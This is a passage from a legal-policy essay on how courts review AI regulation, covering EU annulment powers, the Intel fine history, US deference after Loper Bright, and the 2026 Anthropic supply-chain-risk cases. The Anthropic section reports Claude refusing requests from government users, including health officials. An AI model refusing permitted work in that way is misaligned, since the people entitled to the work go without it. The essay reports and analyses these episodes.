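A decision that restricts a model falls outside this power, so the Court can only uphold it or annul it, in whole or in part. For example, the Commission might order Corvane to withdraw its model from every customer in the EU, when the judges think it would have been enough to make Corvane restore a safeguard it had removed. They could annul the order as disproportionate, but the unsafe version would then be back on sale until the Commission made a new decision. Otherwise they would have to uphold an order they considered too harsh.

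Article 264 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets judges keep an annulled measure in force for a time. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled an EU freeze on the assets of a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, but left it in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

A developer could instead refuse the Commission's request to withdraw the model and, if fined, ask the Court to cancel the fine because the request was unlawful. But it would risk a fine of up to 3% of its turnover, and the judges could still change only the fine.

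Defenders of this asymmetry say that a fine is a single number, which judges can adjust on the evidence, whereas a restriction on a model needs monitoring by people who understand it. That is a good reason for judges not to design safeguards, but a weaker one to bar them from choosing the milder of two measures that the Commission itself had considered. Legislators could not easily remove the asymmetry, because Article 261 allows unlimited jurisdiction only over penalties.

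### Intel's fine, 2009 to 2026

Intel's competition fine has been through every kind of review the EU courts offer.

| Date | Who acted | What happened | Intel's fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | Commission | Found that Intel had abused its dominant position | €1.06 billion |
| June 2014 | General Court | Rejected Intel's challenge | €1.06 billion |
| September 2017 | Court of Justice | Set aside the 2014 judgment and sent the case back | €1.06 billion, still in dispute |
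| January 2022 | General Court | Annulled much of the decision and the whole fine | None |
| September 2023 | Commission | Fined Intel again for the remaining conduct | €376 million |
| October 2024 | Court of Justice | Rejected the Commission's appeal against the 2022 judgment | €376 million |
| December 2025 | General Court | Upheld the new decision but cut the fine | €237 million |

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1129/23* (2025) summarises these stages. The original decision covered eight kinds of conduct between 2002 and 2007. In five, Intel gave computer makers and a retailer rebates and other payments for staying loyal to its processors. In the other three, it paid HP, Acer and Lenovo to cancel, delay or restrict computers that used chips from its rival AMD.

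The Commission had calculated whether an equally efficient competitor could have matched Intel's rebates without losing money. In 2014 the General Court thought it didn't need to check this calculation, since it considered such rebates unlawful regardless of the result. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that the General Court had to examine Intel's criticisms of the calculation because the Commission had relied on it. When the General Court did so, it found mistakes and annulled the findings on all five rebate arrangements.

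The same court therefore reached opposite results on the same decision, and the main difference was whether it checked the calculation. An evaluation of an AI model is also an estimate of something nobody has observed, such as what a determined hacker could do with the model's help. A court that accepted the estimate without checking it might uphold a fine that it would have overturned after a closer review.

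In 2025 the General Court found nothing unlawful in the new fine, but still cut it by 37%. It pointed to the modest number of computers affected by the payments and to the 12-month gap between the restrictions on HP and those on Lenovo. The Commission had already excluded the gap from the infringement's duration, but the judges thought it deserved more weight. They didn't show how the two points led to a 37% cut. Although the Commission has to explain how it calculates a fine, the Court can replace it with a figure that neither side could have predicted.

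Intel also asked the judges to lower the fine because the case had taken so long. They refused, since a firm harmed by a court's delay has to sue the EU separately for damages. Such suits are rarely worth much. The French packaging company Gascogne waited almost six years for the General Court to rule on a cartel fine, and when it sued over the delay, it and its German subsidiary received €5,000 each.

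The law firm Macfarlanes' *Intel saga may finally be at an end* put the length of the Intel case at more than 25 years, which fits a count from AMD's first complaint in 2000. LexBlog counts from the Commission's investigation in 2004. Intel then appealed again, and MLex's *Intel's EU court appeal against reduced €237m fine is published* (2026) reported the official notice in April 2026.

AI developers replace their models every few months, so a firm that overturned a ban after five years would win back the right to sell an obsolete model. If a guilty firm lost its case after 15 years, it would be punished for decisions made by people who had probably left.

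### How often firms win

Intel's case is unusually long, but firms that challenge EU competition fines win something fairly often. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Some statistics to feed the debate on the checks and balances* (2010) counted the General Court's cartel rulings. From 1995 to 2005, the court completely annulled the Commission's decision in 6% of 226 cases, and partly annulled it or cut the fine in another 56%. From 2006 to 2009, the figures were 16% and 27% of 56 cases. The Commission later imposed new fines in all nine cases it had lost completely in the second period.

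Petit (2011) found that almost 45% of challenges to decisions on cartels and other unlawful agreements led to a lower fine, compared with two of 11 challenges to decisions on abuse of dominance. By 2017 about a third of firms that challenged cartel decisions in the General Court won an annulment or a reduction, according to Clifford Chance's *Article on Appealing EU Cartel Decisions Before the European Courts* (2017). Firms' chances seem to have fallen since the 1990s, although the three sources counted different things.

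The most recent count, *Mapping Reversals* (Schrepel and Parrish, 2025), covers the higher court, the Court of Justice, during the decade from 2014 in which Margrethe Vestager was competition commissioner. The Commission lost, at least in part, 30 of the 122 antitrust cases that the court decided. It lost 15 of them purely on procedure, ten purely on substance and five on both. Only four reversals were based on how the Commission had calculated a fine. The count leaves out cases that ended in the General Court, and Schrepel and Parrish think this makes the Commission's record look better than it should.

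They also counted judgments rather than investigations. Three of the 30 came from one inquiry into French supermarkets, and four from a cartel among makers of optical disk drives, so a single mistake by the Commission could count several times. The disk-drive makers gained little by winning, because the Court annulled part of the decision but left their fines unchanged.

The Commission's procedural losses matter most for AI developers. Many involved violations of firms' rights during the investigation or a final decision that didn't match the accusation. The Commission could make either mistake in its first AI cases. A developer's lawyers would benefit from checking the procedure before they challenge the technical findings, though a procedural win often leads only to a second fine.

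We can't tell from any of these figures whether judges review decisions closely enough. If firms rarely win, that may be because the Commission is careful or because the judges are timid.

### What American courts leave to the agency

For 40 years, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, even if they would have read it differently. This practice was called Chevron deference, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), a challenge by fishing companies that objected to paying for government-required observers on their boats. The majority held that courts must use their own judgment about what a law means, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires them to decide all relevant questions of law.

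The ruling left a good deal of deference in place, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. Judges can give weight to an agency's reading of a statute if it is thorough and consistent. Congress can still give an agency power to define a term or fill in details, and judges then check only that the agency stayed within that power and acted reasonably. Judges still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard.

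If Congress required a licence for any "new model" that poses a serious cyber risk, a developer might slightly retrain an old model and say that it isn't new. Judges would decide that question themselves. If the developer instead said that its model isn't dangerous, judges would ask only whether the agency examined the evidence and explained its decision. Congress could have judges apply this looser test to the first question too, by writing in the law that the agency decides which models count as new.

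The looser test can also protect the public from an agency that does too little. In 1983, in a case brought by insurers, the Supreme Court overturned the government's decision to scrap a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had never explained why it didn't simply require airbags. An AI regulator that dropped a safety rule without a good explanation could lose the same way.

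In May 2025 the Supreme Court became more deferential to agencies on technical questions. In Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, it upheld a federal agency's environmental study of an 88-mile railway for carrying crude oil out of Utah. In passages quoted by the law firm Fredrikson, the Court said that a court must be at its "most deferential" when an agency makes "predictive and scientific judgments". Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) argues that the ruling is narrower than it sounds. The law at issue requires agencies to study environmental effects but doesn't dictate what they decide, and the Court still expects their choices to fall within a "zone of reasonableness". Three justices reached the same result without special deference.

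Whether a model could help someone build a weapon is a highly predictive and scientific judgment, so a developer in an American court would usually do better to argue about what the law means than about what the model can do.

Courts mostly cannot apply even the looser test to export control decisions, because Congress exempted them from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on court review. Anthropic therefore probably could not have challenged the June 2026 order against its models in court as arbitrary. It could have argued that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

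The effect of Loper Bright on ordinary cases is still disputed. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, studied disputes over agencies' legal authority for the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that supports strong regulation. Agencies won 57% of them, compared with about 70% under Chevron, according to the group's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*. *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), from the free-market Americans for Prosperity Foundation, treats the same drop as a sign that the ruling is working. *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer said appeals courts have mostly upheld agencies' readings of the law. All three accounts could be right, since agencies won less often than under Chevron but still won most of the disputes.

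*Deference Realities* (2026), a study of about 500,000 published appellate cases, explains that win rates are hard to interpret because agencies and their opponents both adjust their behavior to the rules. If agencies stopped defending their boldest readings of statutes after *Loper Bright*, their win rate could return to 70% without any judge becoming more lenient.

### Can a generalist judge review a capability evaluation?

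Most of these judges have no technical training, so disputes over model evaluations are hard for them to settle. American judges argued about a similar problem in 1976, when a federal appeals court in Washington reviewed limits on lead in petrol. Judge David Bazelon thought judges would get the science wrong if they examined it themselves, and should instead make sure the agency followed a good procedure. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had told judges to review the substance too, so they had to learn enough to do it.

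Leventhal's view works for many of the flaws an evaluation can have. A judge can see that the expert tested an outdated version, left out a comparison or drew a conclusion that the results don't support. It is much harder to tell whether the evaluators tried hard enough, because a written report can't show the result of a test that nobody ran. A developer can therefore mislead a judge by presenting weak tests as proof that its model is safe, and a regulator can do so by dismissing good tests with the claim that a more skilled tester would have found a problem.

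The judges could appoint their own expert, a power the EU courts have but seldom use. In the 1980s the Commission accused wood-pulp producers of fixing prices, largely because their prices moved together. The Court of Justice commissioned its own experts, who concluded that normal market behaviour was a more likely explanation, and in 1993 it annulled most of the decision. A court-appointed expert could help with a disputed evaluation, for example by rerunning some of the tests. But it would be hard to find one who doesn't work for a developer, a government or an organisation that depends on one of them.

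Court-appointed experts would help less in the United States. American judges can appoint experts in ordinary trials, but when they review an agency's decision they normally consider only the evidence the agency had at the time.

A specialist tribunal would review a regulator's decision more fully. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal hears cases in panels of three, which can include economists and accountants as well as lawyers. When a firm appeals against a decision that it broke competition law, the tribunal considers the merits and can make any decision that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could have made.

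The tribunal used that power in a case about an epilepsy drug. In 2016 the CMA fined Pfizer and Flynn Pharma almost £90 million for overcharging the National Health Service. The tribunal set aside the main findings in 2018, and in 2022 the CMA imposed new fines of about £70 million. In 2024 the tribunal found mistakes again, but this time it decided the case itself, concluded that both firms had broken the law and imposed almost the same fines. If the tribunal could only annul decisions, it would have had to send the case back for a third attempt.

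Even so, the case had taken eight years. In 2019 Andrew Tyrie, then the CMA's chair, complained that full appeals made enforcement slow and proposed a narrower form of review. When Parliament gave the CMA new powers over the largest technology firms in 2024, it allowed a full appeal only against fines. The tribunal reviews most other decisions under those powers, including orders to change a product, only for lawfulness. This asymmetry is much the same as the EU's, even though Britain has specialist judges.

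The EU could create a specialist court without changing its treaties, as it did in 2004 for disputes with its own staff, though it abolished that court in 2016. A court for AI alone would have few cases, so a court that also heard other digital cases would make more sense. But Article 261 would still prevent the court from rewriting a restriction on a model.

The boards of appeal in some EU agencies don't have that problem. A firm that disagrees with the European Chemicals Agency about safety tests can appeal to a board with both legal and technical members, which can replace the agency's decision with its own. The firm can then sue in the General Court. A similar board would suit disputes over dangerous models, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, so legislators would probably first have to give a separate agency its power to restrict models.

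## Sanctions imposed for an improper reason

A regulator can follow every step of a fair procedure and still punish a firm for a reason the law doesn't allow. Suppose a regulator fines Corvane, the imaginary developer, for filing a safety report late. If officials misread the date, they made an honest mistake and will probably cancel the fine when Corvane shows them the receipt. If they knew the report was on time and wanted to help a rival, the lateness is a pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one. If they fined Corvane because its chief executive had criticised them on television, the fine is retaliation, punishment for using a legal right such as free speech.

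An agency can give a pretextual reason without retaliating against anyone. In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Commerce Secretary, said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Records showed that Ross had wanted the question since taking office, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court called the explanation contrived and sent the decision back without having to determine his real reason.

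Retaliation is harder to judge when the firm did break a rule. Perhaps Corvane and nine other developers all filed their reports late, and the regulator fined only Corvane. American courts ask whether the authority would have done the same thing without the improper motive. In Mt. Healthy v. Doyle (1977), an Ohio school board had declined to rehire a teacher who had complained to a radio station about a dress code and had made obscene gestures at students. The Supreme Court held that the board could win by showing that it would have let him go anyway. This test stops a guilty firm from escaping a fine by criticising its regulator first. Corvane's best evidence would be that the regulator did not fine the other nine developers.

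In EU law, imposing a sanction for an improper reason is a misuse of powers. To prove it, a firm must show, with objective and consistent evidence, that the authority acted only or mainly for a purpose other than the stated one, and firms rarely succeed.

Officials seldom admit to a bad motive, so judges have to infer it. They look at whether the stated reasons came after the decision or kept changing, and whether officials behaved as if they believed them. In 2026 two American courts examined such evidence about the Defense Department's exclusion of Anthropic and reached opposite conclusions.

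### The dispute over Claude

Most of the facts are undisputed. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, a federal trial court, sets them out in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic held a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI chooses and attacks targets itself. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put such a term in every contract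 for AI services.

The two sides negotiated politely by email while arguing in public. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs and spies out of government technology. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and forced it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly rejected the term on 26 February.

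At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some of them six months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to make the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic" and said the decision was "final".

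The department wrote its reasons after the posts, which went out on a Friday. On Monday 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, produced a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that it wanted a role in approving operations, and that it had been acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the formal designation on Tuesday. Anthropic received the letters on Wednesday, the same day Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close".

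### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that send challenges to different courts, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in both.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010, for the Defense Department | 2018, for federal agencies generally |
| The risk it covers | That "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | That "any person" may sabotage or manipulate information technology |
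| Warning the firm first | Not required by the statute | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Less intrusive measures | The Secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The agency head must find the same |
| Court | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

Both notices were dated 3 March and reached Anthropic on 4 March, according to Lin's ruling and Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). The letter under § 3252 took effect at once, had no end date and gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal to the department. Anthropic saw the documents behind it only after suing.

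As written, both designations were much narrower than Hegseth's post. The § 4713 notice covers only the Defense Department's own purchases, although contractors must pass the ban on to their subcontractors, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. Under § 3252, a contractor could still use Claude in work for its other customers, and even as a general tool for writing military software, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

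### The ruling in California

Lin blocked the President's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation on 26 March, after finding that Anthropic was likely to win. On 27 August she ruled for the company on nearly everything, but she rejected its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers and cleared several agencies that had taken no final action.

She based her finding of retaliation partly on what officials had written. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology", and Michael's memo cited the company's public statements as a reason to distrust it. The department had no record of any supply-chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute became public.

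Lin applied the Eldridge factors to the due process question. A firm has no general right to a government contract, but American courts protect its reputation when an official label comes with the loss of a legal right. This "stigma-plus" rule goes back to a 1971 case in which Wisconsin officials posted notices in liquor shops naming a woman as an excessive drinker and banned the shops from selling to her. Lin found that the government had labelled Anthropic a security risk and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

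She also found no urgency. The record shows that a hearing might have corrected the memo's main technical claim. Anthropic could have done so in a single letter, but nobody had shown it the memo. It gave evidence that it can't see, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests every new version first. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. By the time of the summary judgment, its lawyers had stopped arguing that Anthropic might shut a model down mid-operation and were arguing instead that it might hide a defect in a future version.

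Lin also found the decision arbitrary and contrary to § 3252. Hegseth had stated that no milder measure was available, but nothing showed that he had considered any. The department's rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the negotiator, had written it instead. Two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael had also told the company that a deal was close.

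The judge's order prevents the government from enforcing the wider punishment, but it leaves the department free to stop using Claude and doesn't require anyone to buy from Anthropic.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit, which was reviewing only the § 4713 exclusion, refused on 8 April to suspend it while the case continued. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026). But it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company (quoted in MeriTalk) against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict. It did agree to hear the case quickly.

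The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and those refusals had affected government users more than once. A recent disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in a military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

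Katsas rejected the due-process claim because the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then given it a fair chance to object. Anthropic asked for reconsideration, but MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026) reports that the department refused on 3 June, 91 days after the notice arrived. Hegseth had already said publicly that his decision was final, so Anthropic had little reason to expect a different answer.

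The majority also found no retaliation. It accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion was a serious harm, but saw no causal link between them. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, reproduces the majority's reasoning, which was that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and the department had kept giving it more work. The department also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

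Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute didn't authorise the exclusion, so she didn't need to decide whether the government had retaliated.

### Why the courts disagreed

Part of the answer is the wording of the statutes. Section 3252 requires the government to find "an adversary", and Lin thought a supplier that openly argues about contract terms isn't one. Section 4713 covers acts by "any person", including manipulating a product to "deny" its use. A company that trains a model to refuse certain requests fits those words more easily.

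The fit still isn't obvious, because the definition in § 4713 lists sabotage and malicious functions before "otherwise manipulate", and judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the earlier items. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Henderson rejected the exclusion even under the broader statute, so its wording can't explain the whole split.

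The courts also considered different risks. Lin looked for evidence of sabotage and found none. The majority in Washington worried that Claude might not do what a commander asks. To support that concern, the department needed only Anthropic's own account of how it trains Claude, not evidence of a secret backdoor.

Lin gave much less weight to similar incidents. Claude had refused requests from health officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because they were using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The dispute about a military operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

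The underlying legal question is whether a supplier becomes a supply-chain risk by saying openly what it won't allow. In most industries the answer should be no, because a buyer who knows a product's limits can plan around them. The government's position is stronger with AI, because a contract doesn't reveal all the limits. Nobody can list in advance everything a trained model will refuse. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that the government raised undisclosed guardrails of this kind at a hearing before Lin in July.

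But the statute doesn't matter to the free-speech claim, on which the two courts interpreted largely the same events in opposite ways. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic's advocacy was old and its refusal of the new term was recent. Lin pointed out that the usage restrictions were old too, and that the department had granted a security clearance while they were in force. Both are right, but Anthropic's final refusal and its publicity came at the same time, so the timeline can't show which one prompted the sanctions.

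The burden of proof matters when the evidence is this close. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin decided that speech was a substantial motive and then required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech.

The best evidence for the government is that Hegseth threatened the designation in a private meeting, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied the threat to the contract term. Anthropic's best evidence is that Michael listed the company's behaviour in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. Anthropic would probably have lost its defence work even if it had refused quietly. The ban on any business between Anthropic and the department's other suppliers is much harder to explain as the result of a contract disagreement, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it.

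Deference explains much of the remaining disagreement between Katsas and Lin. In Trump v. Hawaii (2018), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite the President's hostile remarks about Muslims, because the order had a plausible security purpose. Katsas treated Hegseth's language similarly, writing that such rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether official action is lawful. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but wanted a reason that the evidence supported. She asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and the lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no.

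Judges have good reasons for caution here, because they can't assess what a military operation needs and a mistake could get people killed. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the department's distrust of its supplier might be justification enough. But distrust is easy to assert and almost impossible to disprove, so if it suffices, an official who wants to punish a critic only has to say that he no longer trusts the company.

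The government's case for acting without warning is weaker than its case that courts should defer to it on the risk itself. The department planned to go on using Claude for up to six months, and it had been negotiating with Anthropic since the autumn. Giving Anthropic a week to answer the memo would have done little harm. The government could reply that replacing software takes time, and that new contracts had to stop immediately. But on 18 August, five weeks before it ruled against Anthropic, the D.C. Circuit held that the Defense Department should have let Hesai, a Chinese company, see and answer the unclassified evidence before listing it as a "Chinese military company". Section 4713 expressly allows officials to delay notice in urgent cases, which may be why the results differ.

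Political party only partly explains the rulings. Trump appointed both judges in the majority and President Biden appointed Lin, but a Republican president also appointed Henderson, who dissented.

### Where the two cases stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Former defence secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians support the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

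The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

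On 2 April the government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now the § 4713 exclusion keeps Claude out of the Defense Department's purchases, while Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' private dealings.

### When refusing to buy becomes a sanction

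The government's simplest argument is that nobody has a right to sell to it. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that the government can generally choose its suppliers as a private business does. Several agencies told Lin that removing Claude was merely "internal IT housekeeping." If every lost contract counted as a sanction, every disappointed bidder could demand a hearing, and agencies would struggle to drop a supplier with bad security.

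An ordinary customer can stop buying Claude, but unlike the government, it can't forbid its suppliers to use Claude or order hundreds of other customers to stop buying it.

American procurement rules allow officials to bar a firm from all federal contracts only to protect the government, not to punish the firm. The regulations call this "debarment" and describe it as a sanction. The firm gets notice and a chance to respond, and the ban generally lasts no more than three years. The exclusions that Hegseth and Trump announced for Anthropic had no end date.

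Even ending a single contract can violate free-speech rights. Keen Umbehr, who hauled rubbish for a county in Kansas, criticised the officials who ran it, and they ended his contract. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, although a court must weigh the speech against the government's interests as a customer. Lin thought this balancing test didn't apply to Anthropic, because a government-wide ban with a public denunciation went far beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would win even if the test applied.

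Such measures can cost a developer more than a fine. Anthropic estimated that the full set would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The maximum EU fine on a general-purpose model provider would reach $2 billion only if its turnover were about $67 billion. The government pointed to Anthropic's growth that spring, but Lin replied that her injunction was already in force by then. In the weeks before the injunction, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation.

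A narrow exclusion can also lead contractors to drop a product from work the exclusion doesn't cover. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious contractor may find it easier to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that nobody used it on a defence project.

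A workable rule would treat a decision not to buy as a purchasing decision, and a decision that binds other buyers or bars the firm from future work as a sanction. Under that rule, Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity was clearly a sanction. The milder § 4713 exclusion is also a sanction, because it stops other companies from using Claude in their work for the department.

### Can an investigation be a punishment?

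An authority can also hurt a firm without issuing a decision. Suppose officials who dislike Corvane demand three years of internal messages. Reviewing them costs the company $2 million, a tenth of its annual sales. Customers hear about the inquiry and postpone their orders, and engineers stop writing down their safety concerns. If the officials close the inquiry a year later, Corvane has been substantially harmed but has no decision to appeal.

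In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that later that month the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

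The public evidence for retaliation is thin, although Anthropic's fight with the administration makes retaliation an obvious suspicion. The break-ins that both companies disclosed in July are a good reason to ask questions, and the FTC also questioned Anthropic's competitors. A court would need more evidence, such as a demand for Anthropic's communications about its lawsuits against the government.

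In consumer-protection cases the FTC normally uses a "civil investigative demand", which works much like a subpoena. The company can negotiate a narrower version with staff, then ask the commissioners to cancel or limit the demand no later than 20 days after receiving it.

If the commissioners refuse, the company can decline to comply. The FTC can't fine it for that and has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand. The judge will usually agree, because under United States v. Morton Salt (1950) the demand only has to be within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry. The justices accepted that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

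The low bar is justified because an authority investigates to find out what happened, and it can't prove a breach before it has seen the evidence. If Anthropic or OpenAI could delay an inquiry for years by alleging a bad motive, the FTC couldn't check their accounts of the break-ins.

In 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, reported that advertisements on X had appeared next to pro-Nazi posts, and advertisers left the platform. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a demand as part of an inquiry into whether groups had organised illegal advertising boycotts. The material it demanded included the documents from Media Matters' litigation with X.

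When the FTC's commissioners refused to cancel the demand, Media Matters sued without waiting for the agency to go to court. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. She relied on the breadth of the demand and on public remarks by the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and by people he had hired. She also accepted that the demand was already deterring Media Matters from publishing. In October the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend her order while the FTC appealed.

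Whether a court will hear a firm's challenge may depend on where the firm sues. In 2021, soon after Twitter banned Trump, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton demanded documents about its moderation of posts. Twitter sued in California, and the Ninth Circuit ruled that the suit was premature because Paxton's demand had no force until a court enforced it. When Paxton sent a similar demand to Media Matters, the D.C. Circuit let the group's lawsuit go ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit, but either could sue the FTC in Washington, where the agency has its headquarters.

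Media Matters also had an easier case than an AI developer would have. It is a publisher, the FTC was asking about its journalism, and the officials had said what they thought of it. If an AI company's model has broken into another firm's computers, the FTC has a reason to investigate that has nothing to do with speech. To block the inquiry, the company would have to show that the agency would not have investigated if the company had kept quiet.

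## Regulators captured by industry or by politicians

Regulatory capture is the bending of a regulator's decisions to suit a private or political interest. Officials can serve a politician by punishing a firm for criticising the government, or serve a firm, usually by leaving it alone. A punished firm can take the regulator to court, but when officials favour a firm, it has no reason to sue and possibly no one else has the right to.

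### Proving capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation and that the rules work mainly for its benefit. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana set a load limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that competed with the railways by serving two or more stations, while trucks serving only one station could carry 14,000. Stigler expected politically powerful industries to seek control over the entry of new rivals. The board that regulated American airlines had not let a single new major carrier start up since its creation in 1938.

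An established AI developer could gain in the same way from a safety rule that costs €5 million per model, which Google could easily pay but a start-up couldn't. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicts that any agency with the power to approve models will probably be both captured and politicised.

But a rule that helps big firms doesn't prove that they shaped it. Carpenter and Moss complained in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars were inferring capture from who gained. Scholars often cited an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. Olney expected it to become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". The letter records only an interested lawyer's prediction, so it doesn't show what the commission did.

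Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- what the public interest required, in a form that others can dispute
- that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change

They require intent because a firm can benefit from a regulator's mistake, from coincidence, or from a rule that also serves the public. They accept that this strict test may miss some real capture.

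The delay to the EU's AI rules shows how hard the test is to pass. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. That November the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, and in 2026 Parliament and the Council moved the main starting date from August 2026 to December 2027. The companies had asked for something close to this result, but it is harder to show that they caused it, because the technical standards that firms needed in order to comply were late, and the Commission gave that as its reason for the delay.

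It is harder still to show that the delay went against the public interest. In ProMarket, a University of Chicago online publication, Carpenter suggests using the statutes legislators have passed as one measure of that interest. By this measure the delay can't be capture, because the legislators changed the statute. But Stigler's complaint was largely about what industries get from legislators, and a test that treats every statute as the public interest can't detect that. The test works better for a single enforcement decision, where officials are supposed to apply an existing statute.

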